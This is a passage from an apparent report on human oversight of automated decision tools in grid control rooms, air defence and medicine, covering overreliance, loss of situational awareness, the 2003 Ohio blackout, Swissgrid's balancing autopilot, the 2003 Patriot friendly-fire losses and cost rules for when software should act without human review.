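According to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, offering operators a choice of plans in GridOptions mitigates both overreliance on AI advice and neglect of it. Comparing plans does require more thought than pressing "accept", but the GridOptions evaluation didn't test whether the choice reduces either problem.

All the options can also share the same mistake, such as a wrong line status, and their agreement will then make the error look more credible. Using several AI systems might not solve this, because they may use the same data. *More Isn't Always Better* also treats conformity pressure as a risk when several AI systems give advice, and its questionnaire covers whether the AI seemed pushy.

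Comparing options also takes time, and the real-time pattern that Koster and colleagues designed aims for a single plan. So operators are least able to use this remedy when time pressure is likely to make them rely more on the tool.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with two other ways of making people think first: delaying the advice and showing it only on request. As a group, the three designs led to less overreliance than ordinary explanations did, but didn't eliminate it. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most.

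In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. They spent no more time on the task, but they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Deciding first therefore reduced overreliance but also meant they rejected more good advice, which could make it a poor choice for experts who already discount good advice.

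Grid operators often have a remedy in mind before the software produces one, so recording their own first might take only a few seconds. A missile crew with 50 seconds to decide could hardly spare ten seconds for this. Deciding first also does not always prevent mistakes, since everyone in the aircraft experiments did it and some still switched to the wrong answer.

Another approach is for the operator to decide and the AI to argue against the decision. Zinsli, Hamouche and Wäfler, in *Up-skilling human expertise with AI*, recommend this for experts because they think experts gain more from counterarguments than from advice. They base this on five interviews about a dispatching case, so nobody yet knows whether the approach would change operators' decisions or how long the arguments would take.

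### Training with seeded errors

Trainers can include bad advice in exercises so that operators learn what it looks like. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tried this in 2008 with 24 people in a simulated process plant. Those who had seen the decision aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, although still not completely. This took more time, mainly for training but also for the extra checks.

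This kind of training may become more important as tools improve. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, in which people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has seen hundreds of good recommendations in a row has had little practice at recognising a bad one.

Seeded errors also make it practical to measure overreliance. If a tool is right 97% of the time and an operator sees ten recommendations per shift, collecting 30 wrong ones takes about 100 shifts. A trainer can insert 30 in a few simulator sessions. A sample of only ten would give a poor measurement, since an operator who misses a quarter of all errors still has about a 6% chance of catching all ten.

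The simulator also has to resemble normal work, because operators who expect a trick in every exercise will check more than they do on an ordinary shift. Airport security avoids this problem by inserting fictional weapons into real X-ray images during ordinary work, then telling the screener they were fictional. A control room could insert bad recommendations in the same way, but only if the software blocked them from being executed. It would also have to stop inserting them during emergencies, when operators have no time for fake recommendations.

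## What happens to situational awareness when the machine does the work?

Operators can lose track of a system when software runs it for them, and they may then be slow to recover if the software fails. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic explanation. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to specify, which tend to be the routine ones, and leave the operator mainly to watch the automation and take over when it can't handle a situation. Routine work used to keep the operator's skills fresh, so the operator now faces the hardest cases with less practice.

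An experienced process operator can move a plant to a new setting in a few smooth steps, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After long periods of only watching, the expert may overshoot too, and then can't tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from the last correction. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades without use. Operators also need time to understand the plant's current state. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process, but someone who takes over from failed automation has to act without that preparation.

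People are also poor at monitoring. Laboratory studies had already shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm system therefore has to do the monitoring, and Bainbridge asked who would notice if it stopped working.

In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested the claim about skills on experts. They had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation switched off. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. This is worrying for grid operators because their work is almost entirely mental.

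### How researchers measure awareness

Situational awareness covers perceiving a situation, understanding it and projecting how it will develop, and an observer can see only some of this. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 earlier reviews and found 38 tools for measuring awareness, most with little evidence behind them.

The best-supported tool is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley devised. The experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, hides the displays and asks questions. A grid operator might have to say which lines are above 90% of their limits, and which would overload if another line failed. The experimenter then compares the answers with the true state of the simulation. The method is hard to use during real work because a live power grid can't be paused. Writing good questions also requires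 a detailed analysis of the job, and reviewers disagree about whether the interruptions change people's awareness.

Real-time probes avoid the freeze by asking one question at a time while the operator keeps working, and timing the answer. The operator can look at the screen before answering or wait for a quieter moment, so a slow answer may reflect a heavy workload instead of poor awareness. According to Moens and colleagues, the best-known version also hurt performance or added to workload in 6 of 15 studies, while none of the 11 studies that checked SAGAT found either effect.

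SAGAT detected an expected difference in awareness in 85.5% of 152 studies, compared with 64% for that version of real-time probes. However, this measure assumes the researchers' expectations were right, so a tool that correctly found no difference would count as having failed. The comparison also comes from Endsley, who has an obvious interest in SAGAT.

Eye tracking runs continuously without interrupting anyone, but it shows where people look, not what they understand. Bainbridge similarly noted that people can copy numbers into a written log without noticing what they are. Of ten studies that compared eye tracking with SAGAT or a variant, only four found a significant match on any eye measure. Eye movements also change with workload, so a change in gaze is hard to interpret.

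Asking people to rate their own awareness is easy, but the ratings mostly seem to reflect confidence and workload. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes an Australian study in which drivers using automation overestimated their awareness and recognised hazards more slowly than drivers who were steering.

Good situational awareness doesn't guarantee good performance either. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and task performance. For example, an operator may fully understand an overload but have no power station available to relieve it.

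### When the automation fails

In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people an expert system to help with a navigation task, then made it fail. People with low awareness were slower to decide after the failure. How much control people had kept beforehand made a large difference to their awareness. The researchers thought the loss of awareness most likely came from shifting from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

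Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments on this question in 2014. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and correlated the results with that ranking. A correlation of +1 means a measure rose with every step up in automation, and −1 means it fell with every step.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
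|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |

They called this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The results behind the averages varied widely. With more automation, awareness fell in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two.

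Performance after a failure got much worse when the software went from analysing information to choosing the action as well, with a correlation of −0.90 across that boundary. A control-room operator would therefore be more vulnerable after relying on a tool that recommends a switching plan than after relying on one that only lists overloads. But the figure appears to rest on just two experiments, both from the same Berlin research group. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reported a different pattern, in which people recovered worse when software had been carrying out the actions for them, but had higher awareness when the software chose the action. The boundary is a reasonable warning to designers, but its exact position is uncertain.

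Most people in the pooled experiments were students doing fairly simple tasks. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) instead studied licensed nuclear crews in a full control-room simulator. Their situational awareness rose with more automation, and the study found no effect on workload or on performance after a failure.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the automation guiding crews through a test procedure kept working throughout. Automation that helps people manage faults and keeps working could easily improve their performance. Operators' awareness was also tested by asking them which readings were important, and an operator can know that a valve's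 position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.

These are strong objections. The crews' own ratings did show more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, but this is a weaker objection because self-ratings are a poor measure of awareness. Wickens and Onnasch's group accept that the lumberjack effect in real workplaces is an open question. Both sides could be right if automation improves people's awareness of the plant while it is working but leaves them worse off when it stops.

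A later experiment found part of the trade-off in simulated air traffic control. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) divided 204 students between two kinds of software. One highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude and left the student to decide whether the aircraft would come too close. The other moved aircraft apart by itself. Both kinds of software missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts.

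Students with the more automated software took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed, but they resolved about as many. Twelve seconds is about a fifth of the 57 seconds that Spanish controllers had before the first large transformer tripped in 2025. The experiment didn't measure awareness, so it can't show that a loss of awareness caused the delay.

Students were also less likely to resolve a missed conflict when they were busier. For each point that a student's workload rose above their own average, on a ten-point scale, the odds of resolving it fell by a factor of 1.75. Extra manual work may therefore keep operators engaged when demand is low but overload them when it is high.

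### A silent alarm system in Ohio

On 14 August 2003 the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, stopped working without any warning to the operators. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) is the joint official account of what followed. The main events that afternoon were:

- **14:14.** The alarm software stalled. The operators' screens still showed the grid, but no new alarms appeared.
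- **14:27.** A high-voltage line disconnected and reconnected itself. A neighbouring company rang to ask about it, but FirstEnergy's operators had seen no alarm.
- **14:41.** The server running the alarm software failed. A backup took over, with the same stalled program, and failed 13 minutes later.
- **15:05.** A 345 kV line sagged into a tree and disconnected, although it was carrying less than half its limit.
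- **15:08.** Computer staff restarted the main server. They didn't check with the operators whether the alarms were working, and the alarms were still dead.
- **15:32 and 15:41.** Two more 345 kV lines touched trees and disconnected.
- **16:06.** Another major line disconnected under the extra load, and the failure spread out of control within minutes.

The operators had relied on alarms to notice changes, so when no alarms appeared, they assumed the grid was normal. They had an hour between the loss of the first line and the start of the uncontrolled cascade. The investigators concluded that cutting off about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time could have prevented the cascade. Nobody would take such a drastic step on a grid that seemed normal.

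Operators had other clues. One FirstEnergy operator had been worried about low voltages since 13:13 and had asked power stations for support, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*. *Line Failure Alarm System May be Cause of Blackout* (Shepard, 2003) reports at least three conversations between FirstEnergy and the regional coordinator as the trouble grew. But the coordinator also had only a partial view of the grid, because an analyst there had switched off the automatic runs of its state estimator to fix a problem and forgotten to switch them back on.

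The task force also found that FirstEnergy didn't use effective contingency analysis. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to the decisions of people and organisations, and rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. That is fair, since regular contingency studies would have given the operators a second way to discover that their grid was insecure. The nuclear experiment did not include this situation, in which the monitoring tool and the system it monitored were failing together.

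### Showing which tools have stopped

A long silence is itself evidence that an alarm system may be dead. Suppose alarms normally arrive at random at a rate r, and the chance that the software has failed before the silence begins is d. After a silence of length t, the chance that it has failed is

d / (d + (1 − d) × e^(−rt))

With d at one in 1,000, the results are:

| Length of silence | Normally one alarm every 10 minutes | Normally one alarm an hour |
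|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2% | 0.2% |
| 60 minutes | 29% | 0.3% |
| 90 minutes | 89% | 0.4% |

Removing useless alarms reduces alert fatigue, but it also makes a dead alarm system harder to notice. Operators who normally get an alarm every ten minutes have good reason to call the computer staff after an hour of silence, but if alarms normally come once an hour, even 90 minutes of silence is little evidence of a failure. These rates are invented, and real alarms come in bursts, but the problem still exists in practice.

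A better check is to send a test signal through the whole alarm system every minute, from the field equipment to the operator's screen. If the signal doesn't arrive, a separate device sounds an alarm. This is one form of what Bainbridge called "alarms on alarms". The device must not share a server with the alarm software, or one fault could silence both.

Anderson and colleagues show a control-room display that lists the status of the main analysis programs. Running the required assessment every five minutes also helps, because staff then have time to repair the model before the 30-minute deadline if a program fails to solve. Operators make simple cross-checks too, such as checking that the power entering a substation equals the power leaving it.

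Each reading should also show its age, because a value that has stopped updating looks the same as one that is holding steady. A 70% reading from 4 seconds ago justifies very different decisions from one that is 11 minutes old.

Operators also need to know what their monitoring misses. A display could shade substations that have stopped reporting and list both the alarms hidden by a filter and the failures the last contingency study skipped. In Spain, it might have shown how much rooftop solar power the controllers could not see.

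Bainbridge warned that an automatic controller can hide a growing fault by correcting for it until the controller reaches its limit, so the operator sees a steady reading and then a sudden collapse. A voltage display should therefore show the generators' remaining reactive power reserve as well as the voltage. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of research on showing people what an automated agent is doing, describes the wider problem as the automation conundrum, in which supervisors become less likely to notice critical information and step in effectively as automation becomes more reliable.

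### Do people lose skills when AI advises them?

Some of the clearest evidence comes from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres where doctors had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

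The fall is large for such a short time, and these were experienced doctors. But there was no comparison group, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed. The study also can't show whether the doctors had lost skill or were paying less attention when the AI was off.

Learning may suffer as well. In a randomised experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), 52 programmers worked with an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. Bainbridge had a related worry, that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills they learned by running it manually, and their successors never learn those skills.

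Neither result carries over directly to a control room. A colonoscopist looks for the same kind of thing several times a day, but a grid operator may face a serious emergency only once in several years. The operator therefore has less daily practice to lose, but also fewer chances to notice that a skill has gone. The Polish centres could detect a decline because they still did some examinations without AI. A control room that always leaves its tool on would detect a decline only when the tool failed, unless it tested operators without the tool.

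### Keeping operators in practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested a similar idea in 1996 with people who monitored automated engine gauges alongside other tasks. Those who took over the gauges for ten minutes midway through a session were better at catching the automation's later failures. Grid operators could get similar practice during quiet periods by working out a remedy before opening the tool's recommendation.

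Marot and colleagues recommend automating tedious work, such as logging and reporting, that adds nothing to situational awareness. They expect that operators will eventually manage almost no events in real time except unplanned outages that don't reconnect automatically. If so, normal shifts won't provide enough practice, and operators will need more time in simulators.

Simulator drills work best when they vary. In 2013 Casner and colleagues gave airline pilots emergencies they had trained for. The pilots responded well when an event appeared just as it did in training, but much less consistently when it came as a surprise. Bainbridge had pointed out that trainers can't simulate faults nobody has thought of, and recommended teaching general strategies for solving problems. A drill based on the 2003 blackout could disable the alarm system without telling the operators and have a colleague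 phone with a puzzling question.

Trainers should be careful about staging failures in live work. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer if trainers deliberately made it fail more often to keep people alert. Trainers can avoid this by using a simulator, or by telling operators straight after a staged error that it was a test.

Predictive displays help with projection, the hardest part of awareness to maintain while monitoring. They show where a reading is heading, for example that a voltage will pass its limit in four minutes if it keeps rising at the current rate. In 2015, Shanqing Yin and colleagues tested several versions with 50 people, none of them professional operators, who ran a simulated mixing plant. More detailed predictions generally helped, but a display with an intermediate level of detail produced the best overall results. Predictive displays can also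 mislead when conditions change suddenly, as they did in Spain at 12:32.

Good handovers can replace some of the time operators used to spend getting a feel for the plant. The best evidence again comes from hospitals. Amy Starmer and colleagues reported in 2014 that medical errors fell by 23% at nine children's hospitals after doctors adopted a fixed handover structure and were trained to use it. The study compared the same hospitals before and after the change, so other improvements may have contributed.

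Software could prepare part of a control-room handover. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* describes two designs, a short replay of recent events and a timeline with bookmarks, for people who return to supervising drones after an interruption. A language model could also write a summary, but the incoming operator could not spot an omission without checking the log. The outgoing operator should check the summary before leaving and add anything that seemed odd but did not set off an alarm.

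## When should the machine act without asking?

Software should act without asking if waiting for a person would do more harm than the person's check would prevent. For a single type of action, a simple rule puts this into numbers. Automate when

p_m × L < p_h × L + D

L is the loss from a wrong action, and D is the loss from review, including both the delay and the reviewer's time. The machine is wrong in a share p_m of cases when it acts alone, and this share becomes p_h after human review.

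Suppose a wrong action costs 100, the machine is wrong 5% of the time, and review cuts that to 2%. The average cost per action is then:

| Loss from delay | Machine alone | With review | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | Keep the review |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | Automate |

Review prevents an average loss of 3 per action, so it is worth keeping only while the delay costs less than that.

The rule works well in easy cases. A short circuit can destroy equipment within a second, so protective relays act alone, even though automatic disconnections also helped to spread the Iberian blackout. Delaying tomorrow's switching plan by ten minutes does little harm, so someone should check it. In the harder cases between these two, the right choice depends on error rates that usually nobody has measured.

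### What the rule leaves out

The rule includes only one kind of loss, but software can act when it shouldn't or fail to act when it should. For example, a missile battery can shoot down an airliner or let a missile through, and human review may make one mistake less likely and the other more likely. A fuller rule would give each mistake its own probability and loss.

Averages also hide irreversible losses. Losing 100 on one action in 20 costs an average of 5 per action, and so does losing 50,000 on one action in 10,000. A company can absorb the small losses and learn from them, but the large one might bankrupt it. If nobody can undo an action, it makes sense to keep human review even when the rule narrowly favours automation.

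Reviewers may also miss the machine's mistakes if they see only the data that misled it. In the example they catch 60% of mistakes, but with only that data they might catch 10%, which would leave 4.5% of actions wrong. Review would then reduce the expected loss by only 0.5 per action, and under the rule the machine should act without asking even when the delay adds a loss of 1. But it might be better to give reviewers an independent source, such as the recent satellite picture that could have shown the school in Minab. If that let them catch 80% of mistakes, review would reduce the expected loss by 4 per action.

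Rare events make it even harder to show that the machine is reliable enough to act without asking. Suppose a wrong action does 10,000 times as much harm as the delay for review, and reviewers catch 60% of errors. Automation is then better only if the machine is wrong less than once in 6,000 actions. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need about 18,000 trials without an error. A control room that has ten such emergencies a year would take 1,800 years to collect them, so the evidence has to come from simulators, which may leave out whatever makes the real event unusual.

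### From ignored adviser to autopilot

Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss transmission grid, now has software make a decision that its operators used to make. When supply and demand don't match, Swissgrid buys balancing energy, mostly from hydroelectric stations. Secondary energy follows a signal that Swissgrid sends every second, and it reaches full power in five minutes. Tertiary energy is cheaper, but Swissgrid has to order it at least 2.5 minutes before a plant starts to change its output, and the plant then takes ten minutes to reach full power.

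An operator who expects a shortage can save money by ordering tertiary energy early, which also keeps secondary energy free for critical situations. If the forecast is wrong, Swissgrid pays for energy the grid didn't need and then for secondary energy in the opposite direction to cancel it. Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot* describes software that forecasts the imbalance and chooses which kind of energy to use.

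The fullest account of how the Optimizer reached the control room comes from Steiner, in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*. The tool grew out of several master's theses. When the prototype arrived, operators were sceptical and asked why a machine should suddenly be better at something they had done for decades. They hardly used it, partly because it took so much of their time. Swissgrid brought in interns to help in the control centre, and the interns increased its use.

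The teams then decided at a joint meeting to simply try full automation. Between January and May 2025 they turned the adviser into an autopilot that activates balancing energy automatically. Operators monitor the system and regularly check and categorise the results. According to Swissgrid's plan for its balancing markets, the Optimizer has been in use since May 2024 and has run as an autopilot since April 2025.

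The rule helps explain why automation was attractive. Each recommendation took up a busy operator's time, while a single wrong order usually costs a modest amount and affects a short period. But the story doesn't show that the advice was good. The interns showed only that people with enough time would use the tool. The project also aimed for the highest possible usage rate, which makes it easy to treat operators' reluctance as an obstacle instead of a possible warning. Steiner is Swissgrid's communications manager, so an outside check would be especially useful.

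### What the Swiss regulator found

Swissgrid (2026) reports that it activated 22% less secondary energy in the first ten months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024. It credits both better solar forecasts and the Optimizer, without separating their effects. Full-year figures come from the Swiss electricity regulator, in ElCom's *Potenza di regolazione ed energia di regolazione 2025* (2026):

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
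|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary energy | 339 GWh | 259 GWh | −24% |
| Tertiary energy | 772 GWh | 902 GWh | +17% |
| Cost of both | CHF 240.6 million | CHF 177.3 million | −26% |

The Optimizer should produce this shift from secondary to tertiary energy, but the shift explains little of the saving. At 2024's average prices, the energy Swissgrid used in 2025 would have cost about CHF 236 million, only CHF 5 million less than the year before. The other CHF 59 million of the saving came from lower prices.

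The Optimizer may have lowered the average price of secondary energy by avoiding the most expensive offers. But tertiary energy also became cheaper per unit, although Swissgrid bought more of it, so something else must have affected the market. ElCom describes one likely cause, a price cap of €1,000 per MWh on some offers of secondary energy from March 2025. Very large imbalances also became rarer that year. The Optimizer was already giving advice for much of 2024, so comparing 2024 with 2025 is not a before-and-after test of it.

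The regulator, ElCom, also examined individual days in *Besondere Ereignisse in der Regelzone Schweiz im Jahr 2025* (2026). On 3 February, Swissgrid activated more than 200 MW of secondary energy and more than 200 MW of tertiary energy in opposite directions within a short time. ElCom asks whether the Optimizer acted badly. On 2 March, the weather changed abruptly and solar output rose, but tertiary plants were still adding power to a grid that now had a surplus. Offsetting the surplus took about 300 MW of secondary energy, and the imbalance price reached about −€3,000 per MWh. ElCom thinks the Optimizer may have contributed to that too.

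Both cases came before the autopilot, when a person presumably still placed the orders. If the Optimizer was at fault, human approval didn't prevent the mistake. The regulator wants Swissgrid to improve the software so that it orders opposing energy less often, and does not propose going back to manual control.

A third case came after automation, on 6 September, when France asked Switzerland for emergency help with France's own surplus. This used up some of the tertiary offers that Swissgrid needed, and the imbalance price reached −€6,826 per MWh, the most extreme of the year. ElCom attributes the price to the French request but warns that if the Optimizer does not account for such requests, it will underestimate what tertiary energy costs, and consumers will pay the difference. An operator who only checks whether the software picked the option it calculated to be cheapest would not notice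 the underestimate.

Average savings could hide such cases. Half of the cost of balancing energy in 2025 was incurred in about 7.5% of the year, and 19 quarter-hours, less than five hours in all, accounted for more than 5% of the total cost. Operators would learn more by reviewing those periods than by checking a random sample.

### The Patriot deaths of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were few friendly aircraft to hit by mistake.

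A Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the British inquiry's findings. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the aircrew couldn't see. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler backup signal. Its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew had only a radio relay through another battery and a poor picture of the airspace.

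The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But their training had focused on reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system, not on recognising false alarms.

According to the American Forces Press Service (2004), US investigators blamed the failed identification equipment and found that the crew had followed the rules without negligence. The British inquiry also found that the crew had complied with the rules, but listed the rules themselves among the causes. The British finding is more useful to designers of such systems, because another crew could follow the same rules with the same result.

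After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before each shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then a computer displayed a ballistic missile, which Hawley says was a false track caused by electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare, but either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, and the interceptor searched for a target with its own seeker and found the F-18.

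The error rate for the rule should be the share of engagements that are wrong, because the rule concerns actions the machine is about to take. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that US Patriot batteries made only 11 engagements, nine of them against real missiles, so 18% were wrong. With so few engagements, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 52%. The rate per flight is much lower, since Patriot shot down roughly one in 20,000 of the approximately 41,000 coalition flights counted by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon.

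The board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but were a poor match for airspace with more than 4,000 friendly flights per enemy missile. It called for more operator oversight and control. An Army briefing had already recommended running the system manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

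But caution can go too far. After the F-18's loss, the Air Force required its own approval for every Patriot shot. Hawley thinks this effectively removed the batteries from the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. No more missiles came, so the effect of the delay is unknown.

An operator's presence also doesn't guarantee a useful check. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but Hawley found that the crews' training never covered this. Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode since 1992 and so had a position to defend, but the Army's own inquiry also called the system too lethal for crews with such limited training. Hawley argues that a system with a poorly prepared crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever its mode.

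### Deciding in advance

People can often make the decision before the emergency and leave only the action to the machine. In a pre-approved grid scheme, engineers might decide that if a certain line fails, a relay should disconnect a certain power station to prevent overloads elsewhere. The operator arms the scheme when flows are high enough to need it and disarms it afterwards. The operator has minutes or hours to decide whether to arm it, and the relay still acts in a fraction of a second.

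Swiss balancing works similarly. Swissgrid reserves capacity two days to about a week ahead and has the energy offers 25 minutes before a delivery period begins, so most of the terms are settled before the software sends a signal.

These schemes fail when events differ from those the engineers studied, as automatic load shedding did in Iberia. Patriot's developers also set its classification criteria in advance, basing them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. Ministry of Defence investigators thought the criteria should have been much narrower, reflecting the known threat from Iraq. An armed scheme would be safer if it expired after a few hours unless an operator confirmed that the conditions still applied.

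### When a veto is real

The software can also announce an action and carry it out after a set time unless an operator objects. This veto window gives the operator real control only if it is long enough for them to understand the situation.

Suppose an operator takes 30 seconds to notice the announcement and 10 seconds to cancel the action. In a window of W seconds, W − 40 are left for understanding. Assume this takes 150 seconds on average, as long as one Australian grid operator needed to investigate an alarm, and that times vary widely (following an exponential distribution). The chance that the operator finishes in time is

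1 − e^(−(W − 40) / 150)

As before, the machine is wrong 5% of the time, a wrong action causes a loss of 100, and an operator who has enough time catches 60% of the errors. Each minute of waiting causes a loss of 0.4.

| Window | Operator finishes in time | Actions still wrong | Average cost, with delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 5.0% | 5.0 |
| 1 minute | 12% | 4.6% | 5.0 |
| 3 minutes | 61% | 3.2% | 4.4 |
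| 5 minutes | 82% | 2.5% | 4.5 |
| 10 minutes | 98% | 2.1% | 6.1 |

A one-minute veto window has no net benefit here, because the delay causes as much loss as the operator's objections prevent. The best window is about three and a half minutes. The operator would need nearly six and a half minutes to finish reviewing the action in 90% of cases.

A veto adds much less delay if the process already includes a wait. Swiss plants get their tertiary orders at least 2.5 minutes before they start to respond. If Swissgrid could cancel an order during that time, the operator would finish checking it in about half of cases without delaying the response. Secondary energy follows a new signal every second, so an operator can't veto individual signals, only switch off the whole process.

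The missile crew in the Tornado case also had about a minute. A trained missile crew should recognise a threat faster than a grid operator can investigate an alarm, so the 12% doesn't apply directly. But this crew lacked the information they needed, and more thinking might not have helped. Waiting probably would have helped, because the aircraft's movements were about to correct the mistake. A window can therefore be useful if it lets new data arrive, even when nobody has time to analyse the old data.

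The choice between a veto and an approval requirement also determines what happens if the operator is still undecided when time runs out. With a veto the action goes ahead, and with an approval requirement it doesn't. A veto makes more sense when failing to act is the worse mistake, as it is when many missiles are arriving. Requiring approval is safer when the sky is full of friendly aircraft.

### Limits, first steps and fallbacks

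Software can also act alone on small matters and ask about large ones. Rearranging the rule gives the loss at which it should start asking:

L = D / (p_m − p_h)

If an order for 100 MW of extra tertiary power over 15 minutes is a mistake, Swissgrid has to cancel the 25 MWh with the same amount of secondary energy. At ElCom's average costs for 2025, the mistake costs about CHF 8,500. In a quarter-hour when secondary energy costs CHF 3,000 per MWh, it would cost more than CHF 75,000. With the error rates from the first example and CHF 500 for delay and staff time, asking an operator is worthwhile only when a mistake would cost more than about CHF 17,000. The software should therefore place the order itself when costs are average and ask an operator when secondary energy is that expensive.

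Small orders can add up, so the software also needs a limit on their running total, like the one ESMA recommends for trading algorithms. A separate rule could make the software ask an operator before it orders tertiary energy in the opposite direction to secondary energy already in use. That rule would have alerted an operator to the events of 3 February.

If part of an action is easy to reverse, the machine can start that part while a person considers the rest. Suppose a reserve plant needs ten minutes to warm up and the operator needs three to decide whether to use it. If the plant warms up while the operator decides, it is ready in ten minutes instead of 13, and a wrong start wastes only some fuel. But the reversible part must not trigger the rest of the action. In the Patriot missile system, making the launchers ready looked reversible, but in automatic mode it caused them to fire.

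The software also needs a safe fallback for when it loses data or gets no answer. The Optimizer has a good one, because if it stops, secondary energy still responds to imbalances and operators can order tertiary energy themselves, as long as they stay in practice. A trading firm can use its kill switch. An air-defence battery has no fallback that is safe in every situation, since holding fire protects friendly aircraft but exposes the people the battery defends.

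### Automation that changes with workload

With adaptive automation, software takes over some tasks when the operator is busy and returns them when the workload drops. The trigger might be the number of waiting alerts, slow reactions from the operator, or a particular event such as a missile attack. In a simpler version, the operator chooses when to hand tasks over.

The rule can give the workload at which the software should switch from asking to acting. In the first example, review is worth keeping until the loss from delay reaches 3. The loss grows by 0.4 a minute, so this happens after 7.5 minutes. In the queue model for alerts, an operator who needs two minutes per case and is busy 73% of the time takes an average of 7.5 minutes to clear each alert, including its wait in the queue. The software should therefore ask when the operator is busy less than 73% of the time and act without asking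 when the workload is higher.

Operators tend to be busiest when something unusual is happening, which is also when the software is most likely to be wrong. In a storm that has damaged sensors, the 5% error rate might rise to 15%. If review still caught 60% of errors, it would save 9 per action instead of 3, enough to justify a wait of more than 22 minutes. It is therefore safer to automate routine work, such as ordinary balancing, so that the operator has time for unusual decisions.

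Changing modes also creates the risk that operators will lose track of the current mode. The officer who ordered the launchers to ready lost track of a mode even though people had set it and it had not changed. Keeping track is harder when software changes modes by itself, so the display should always show which actions the software can take alone, and the software should alert the operator before it changes modes.

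## What do laws and standards require of the human?

A company or an armed force usually decides for itself which actions its software can take alone. Where a person approves or supervises the software's actions, a law or standard may require that person to be competent, to be able to understand the tool and intervene, and to be accountable for the outcome. Most rules cover only some of these requirements, and few require evidence that the supervision works.

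| Rule | What it covers | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI, including some grid tools | From 2 December 2027 for those tools |
| NERC reliability standards | North American grid companies, whatever software they use | Yes |
| Guidance from CISA and partner agencies | AI in industrial control systems | No |
| Directive 3000.09 | US weapons with autonomous functions | Yes, inside the Pentagon |

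### What the EU AI Act requires

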